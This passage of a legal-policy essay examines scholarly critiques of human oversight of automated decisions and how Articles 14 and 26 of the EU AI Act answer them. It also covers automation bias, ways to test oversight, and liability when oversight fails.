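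Koulu shares much of this view. In her April article, in which she thanked Koivisto for comments, she wrote that EU policy documents "mystify" human abilities and that accountability rules built on "a supreme human overseer" are flawed if lawmakers adopt them uncritically. She also noted that people build their own biases into software, so neither humans nor software are neutral. Koivisto's complaint that lawyers have imported this "human" from the language of technology resembles the argument about the words "user" and "deployer" that Koivisto made with Koulu and other colleagues.

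Much of the December article also describes what lawyers believe. When Koulu writes that "we attribute to humans the ability to produce legitimacy", she does not commit herself to thinking that they have it. But in the abstract she credits discretion with providing common sense and preventing gross miscarriages of justice, and in the conclusion she calls its loss worrying. These are claims about how well people decide, and she offers no comparison with software or stricter rules to support them.

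The existing evidence is hard to interpret. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy, while the judges did the reverse. Posner and Saran consider the judges' willingness to depart from rules a strength, because following a rule can produce a bad outcome. Koivisto could cite the same result as evidence of a human defect, since being likeable is not a legal ground for winning an appeal.

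Koulu needs a way to tell a wise exception from a biased one. The only one she offers is reason-giving, but a judge swayed by sympathy can still write an opinion in respectable legal terms.

Koulu's argument survives the criticism better if she claims only that someone must have the power to depart from a rule when it produces an injustice its drafters did not foresee, rather than that people generally decide better than software. Koivisto accepts part of this, since she notes that legislators leave some provisions vague on purpose so that officials can adapt them, and that designers cannot build all discretion into the software. Neither scholar establishes how often officials use that power well. In the same article, Koulu called for empirical research on how officials and judges make everyday decisions, which any fair comparison with software would need.

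## 2021 to 2026: Article 14 of the AI Act compared with her critique

The European Commission published its proposal for an AI Act on 21 April 2021, four months after Koulu's December article. Article 14 of the proposal already required human oversight of high-risk AI systems, the categories to which the Act attaches its main safety duties. The Finnish government thought this requirement needed clarifying. The Constitutional Law Committee of Finland's parliament heard Koulu as one of its experts, according to Perustuslakivaliokunta's *Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 37/2021 vp* (2021), the committee's opinion on the proposal. The committee noted that the Act was formally a product safety law, but thought its effects on fundamental rights were too large to treat it as only that. (This was the committee's view, and is not evidence of what Koulu told it.)

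Much of Article 14 can be explained by the product safety model, under which the law mainly regulates the manufacturer before the product goes on sale. Koulu worried mainly about what happens later, between an official and a claimant.

### A law that does not apply yet

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages, as the law firm Cooley (2026) explains. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the Commission proposed a second regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025, in the same package as its changes to the GDPR, and it took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the first high-risk duties six days before they would have applied.

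Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include decisions on benefits, credit, recruitment and asylum. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as lifts, the date is 2 August 2028 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, respectively.

The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14. The European Commission labels passages that the Omnibus amended in its online text, *Article 14*, current to 27 July 2026, and has labelled none here. Article 26(2), on the organisations that use these systems, is also unchanged since 2024. Nobody has to comply with either provision yet, so any judgment of how well they work is a prediction.

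Legislators changed parts of the proposal between 2021 and 2024. Griesel and Matschak (2025) analyse the proposal in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*. The first paragraph of Article 14 stayed almost the same. But under the proposal, overseers were to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations, and under the final text they are to "properly understand" the relevant ones. The demand for competent overseers, which appeared only in the preamble of the proposal, became a binding duty.

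### Which systems the article covers

Article 14 may not apply to some of the software Koulu writes about. The Act covers only systems that infer from their input how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes software that merely executes rules written by people. A program that refuses a benefit whenever an applicant's income exceeds a fixed limit would probably not be covered.

In a joint statement to a Finnish government consultation in August 2020, Koulu and Koivisto (2020) had already objected to separating rule-based systems from learning ones. The consultation concerned a plan to allow automated administrative decisions only where the software followed preset rules. Koulu and Koivisto thought the distinction was too categorical, because complex systems often combine methods and rule-based software can be opaque too. They asked, for instance, whether an authority could use data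 mining to devise a rule if a person approved the rule before use. Their objection also applies to the Act, since an official can defer to a rule-based program as easily as to a learning one. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, applies whichever method is used.

A provider can also treat a system listed in Annex III as not high-risk if the system only does preparatory work and does not profile people. This exception makes sense only if the person who finishes the work actually makes the decision, which is the assumption Koulu wanted lawmakers to check.

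### Article 14 against the 2020 objections

Koulu wrote both 2020 articles before there was a draft of the AI Act. The conclusions below apply her objections to the adopted text and are not her own.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". This addresses part of her complaint that EU policy overlooked developers, because each provider now has to think about the overseer before it sells the system. The requirement also comes close to her April 2020 call for better interaction design.

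In her 2024 paper on legal interaction, Koulu read Article 14 as a design rule about how interfaces should look and what they should let people do. She also noted that designers can protect fundamental rights only if they know which rights a system might affect, and that it is unclear how many do. A company can hire a lawyer, but the lawyer depends on the designers to explain the system.

Under paragraph 2, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Koulu had criticised the White Paper for making oversight the main protection once a system was in use. The Act makes it one of several safeguards, alongside rules on data quality, accuracy and risk management. But the paragraph also recreates Bainbridge's irony, because the overseer is left with the errors that developers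 could not remove, which are probably the hardest to notice. The aim also leaves out much of what Koulu thought people contribute to legal decisions, since an official can reduce risk without hearing the claimant.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider must build them into the system, identify measures for the deployer (the organisation using the system), or do both. For a benefits office, the provider could make the software hold back every refusal until an official has opened the file, or instruct the office to have a senior official review refusals. This improves on the White Paper's four loose examples. Its weak point is that the provider chooses the measures, even though it may never have seen the office and has a commercial reason not to prescribe expensive ones.

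Under paragraph 4, the system must enable overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- interrupt the system, with a stop button or something similar.

Koulu had found no explanation in EU policy of what an overseer needs, and Article 14 is the Act's fullest answer. The power to override matters most for her cases. A stop button makes sense for a machine that might hurt someone, but in a benefits office it would halt thousands of claims without correcting any.

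In their Verfassungsblog post, Schwemer and Koivisto object that the list presumes "almost superhuman capacities". That is a little unfair to the final text, which requires providers to make these tasks possible and mentions automation bias, one of the main reasons people fail at them. But the criticism does hold for the tasks combined, because one person has to monitor, detect, interpret and intervene, and the article doesn't limit how many files that person handles in a day.

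The duty on automation bias is weaker than it looks. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that it falls on providers and covers only awareness, although the system's design and the setting in which people use it both cause the bias. A provider could put a warning on the screen and argue that it had complied, even if the official reading it still had only two minutes per file. Enforcement is also difficult, because a regulator would have to know what the official would have decided without the software to prove over-reliance. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the Act should regulate the risk of bias directly. They also want the technical standards that will add detail to the Act to draw on research into how people work with AI, and to hold deployers accountable as well as providers.

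Paragraph 5 is the only part of the article that requires a human check of each decision. It covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. In the invented benefits office, where reviewers corrected 100 of 500 errors, an equally good, independent second reviewer would catch a fifth of the remaining 400, bringing the total to 180. If both reviewers tended to miss the same errors, the gain would be smaller, perhaps zero. The EU or a member state can waive the second check for police, migration, border and asylum authorities if it considers the check disproportionate, so the exception includes the asylum cases Koulu worries about.

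The deployer's main duty is in Article 26(2) of the Act, which requires deployers to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This wording closely follows the data protection regulators' 2018 test, which Koulu had singled out, and it is the part of the Act that best addresses her complaint that the overseer is unspecified. Whether "support" includes enough time is open to interpretation. Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own staff, and an office could cite it to defend a heavy workload.

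The Act leaves two of her objections largely unanswered. It requires providers to test their systems, but it does not set the share of errors overseers should catch or require anyone to measure the share they do catch. It also does not define what an overseer must do with an ordinary file for the intervention to count as meaningful. An office could therefore appoint qualified people, train them, keep its logs for the required six months and still have the empty procedure she described in December 2020.

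### "User", "deployer" and the missing citizen

The Act gives the person affected by a decision less than it gives the overseer. Deployers must tell people when they use a high-risk system listed in Annex III on them. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a decision can generally ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. People can also complain to the market surveillance authority. But the Act does not give them a right to speak to the overseer or to have a person reconsider the decision, so for that they must rely on the GDPR or national law.

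Koivisto and colleagues examined this gap through the Act's vocabulary in a 2024 article, written before the Act was adopted. The 2021 proposal used the word "user" for any person or body using an AI system under its authority, and the final Act calls the same party the "deployer". They found that this legal meaning of "user" does not match the one in human-computer interaction research, which has a rich theory of what a user is. In a benefits office, a computer scientist would probably call the caseworker at the screen a user, and perhaps also the claimant filling in an online form. Under the Act, the office itself is the deployer, the caseworker is someone to whom it assigns oversight, and the claimant has neither role.

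They describe such imported terms as transplants, or even irritants, in legal language. Because the Act binds both companies and authorities, its terms have little connection to public law, which deals with the unequal power of the state and the citizen. For example, a bank and an immigration authority are both deployers, although only the immigration authority can deport people. The scholars expect courts to have trouble predicting what the borrowed terms mean, and they worry that the new role of deployer will obscure who holds power over whom.

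The vocabulary is probably more a symptom than a cause. Renaming the claimant would not get her a hearing, and administrative law still binds an authority whatever the Act calls it. But the omission fits Koulu's Finnish study with Terhi Esko. India Education Diary's *Empowering Citizens* reports that the study's respondents did not really expect citizens to understand the technology and treated them mainly as targets of decisions.

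### Koulu's turn to the interface

Since the Act's adoption, Koulu has concentrated on the interface between the person and the system. In the abstract of a May 2025 talk, the University of Oxford's *Human oversight and the AI interface* (2025), she described human control as a "central ordering principle" of EU technology regulation. She proposed to study the interface as the place where people perform oversight, to examine both what lawmakers hope human control will achieve and what its limits are.

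This continues her 2020 argument but applies it to a more practical subject, the design of interfaces. If the software shows a refusal in red with a large "confirm" button and hides the claimant's letter behind two menus, the designer has influenced the review before the official begins. Koulu's earlier project on public administration, described on the University of Helsinki's *DARE* page, started from the premise that interfaces cannot be neutral because people design them, and aimed to find out whether those interfaces comply with the law.

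Schwemer and Koivisto cite the then forthcoming text by Koulu and Koivisto for the point that putting a human in the loop both reflects and reproduces the human/machine dichotomy. Koulu had made the same criticism of the Fitts list, and it is now directed at binding law. Article 14 is open to this criticism because it divides the work between a system that produces outputs and a person who supervises them. It is less useful when the two produce a decision together, for example when an official drafts reasons with a language model and edits them along the way.

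### How anyone could tell whether oversight works

The word "effectively" in Article 14 means regulators need a way to test whether human oversight works. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe a choice between checklists, which are simple but may miss bad oversight, and experiments with real overseers, which are expensive and have to cover many different settings.

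An inspector with a checklist could confirm that the benefits office has an override button and that its staff attended a course. To test the oversight itself, the office could plant 50 wrong decisions among the files and remove them before any letters went out. If officials caught ten, the detection rate would be about 20%, with a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish an office that catches a fifth of its errors from one that catches most of them. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, and the office would need to repeat the test when the software or the claims changed. A large authority could afford this, but a small employer that uses AI to screen job applicants probably could not, so a checklist for small deployers and tests for large ones seems a sensible compromise.

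The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, offers practical advice rather than a legal interpretation in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). It recommends training and support for operators, explainable decisions and clear interfaces, and says operators should have "fitting intentions". Article 26(2) contains nothing equivalent to this last recommendation, and an official can be competent, trained and authorised without wanting to find errors, particularly if managers reward speed.

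Intentions also matter to the argument that oversight can make AI fairer. Developers test for the kinds of discrimination they have thought of, and an attentive official may notice another, such as a run of refusals to people with irregular incomes. Since the Act's aim includes protecting fundamental rights, noticing this would be part of the official's job. But the experiments on hiring and lending showed that overseers bring their own biases. An official who sees one file at a time will also often miss a pattern that someone looking at the statistics for all the files is better placed to find.

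Melanie Fink, a professor of European law at Leiden, wrote the chapter on Article 14 in a commentary published in May 2026. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), she organises the requirements around the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. She thinks oversight works best when legislators or organisations set a goal for it beforehand that suits human abilities. In her view, people are poor at double-checking the accuracy of an algorithm's output, but they can listen to the person affected.

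Fink's distinction helps to explain what is missing from Article 14. The article concentrates on finding faults, the task at which people are less reliable, and does not mention listening. Koulu also thought that one of the main things a human adds to a legal decision is the chance to be heard. A legislator who accepted both scholars' views would keep the official who talks to claimants and look for additional ways to catch errors.

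Several researchers want institutions to take over part of the oversight. Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop?*, examined the skills, motivations and biases that judges bring to AI-supported decisions, and concluded that overseeing high-risk systems is too big a task for judges alone. *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (2026) proposes dedicated oversight bodies, because judges may lack full control over the systems they use. For public administration, *Beyond Human Oversight* recommends that legislators require quality management systems and rely less on individual overseers.

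These proposals address the part of Koulu's critique that deals with undetected errors. A quality team can recheck samples and compare offices, which no caseworker can do between files. It would still not help the claimant whose partner controls the money, because her file contains no error and she needs someone to listen to her.

### Who is liable when oversight fails

The EU has no special liability rule for failed oversight. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, so claims against a deployer or its staff depend mainly on national law, or on the GDPR if the deployer broke data protection rules. The new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective software in products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a wrongly refused benefit.

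An earlier Finnish bill would have made the head of an agency answerable for its automated decisions, but a parliamentary committee rejected this as artificial. In their August 2020 statement, Koulu and Koivisto agreed with the committee. They wanted responsibility among public officials to lie as close as possible to the person who uses or supervises the system, because they feared that officials would have less reason to avoid mistakes if responsibility became too remote or diffuse.

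On its own, that proposal could turn the overseer into a moral crumple zone. They therefore added the condition that the official must have a real opportunity to influence the decision, and warned that interface design and automation bias together could remove that opportunity. Article 26(2) meets part of this condition by requiring overseers to have authority and competence. A country that holds overseers personally responsible would also have to give them time to read the files.
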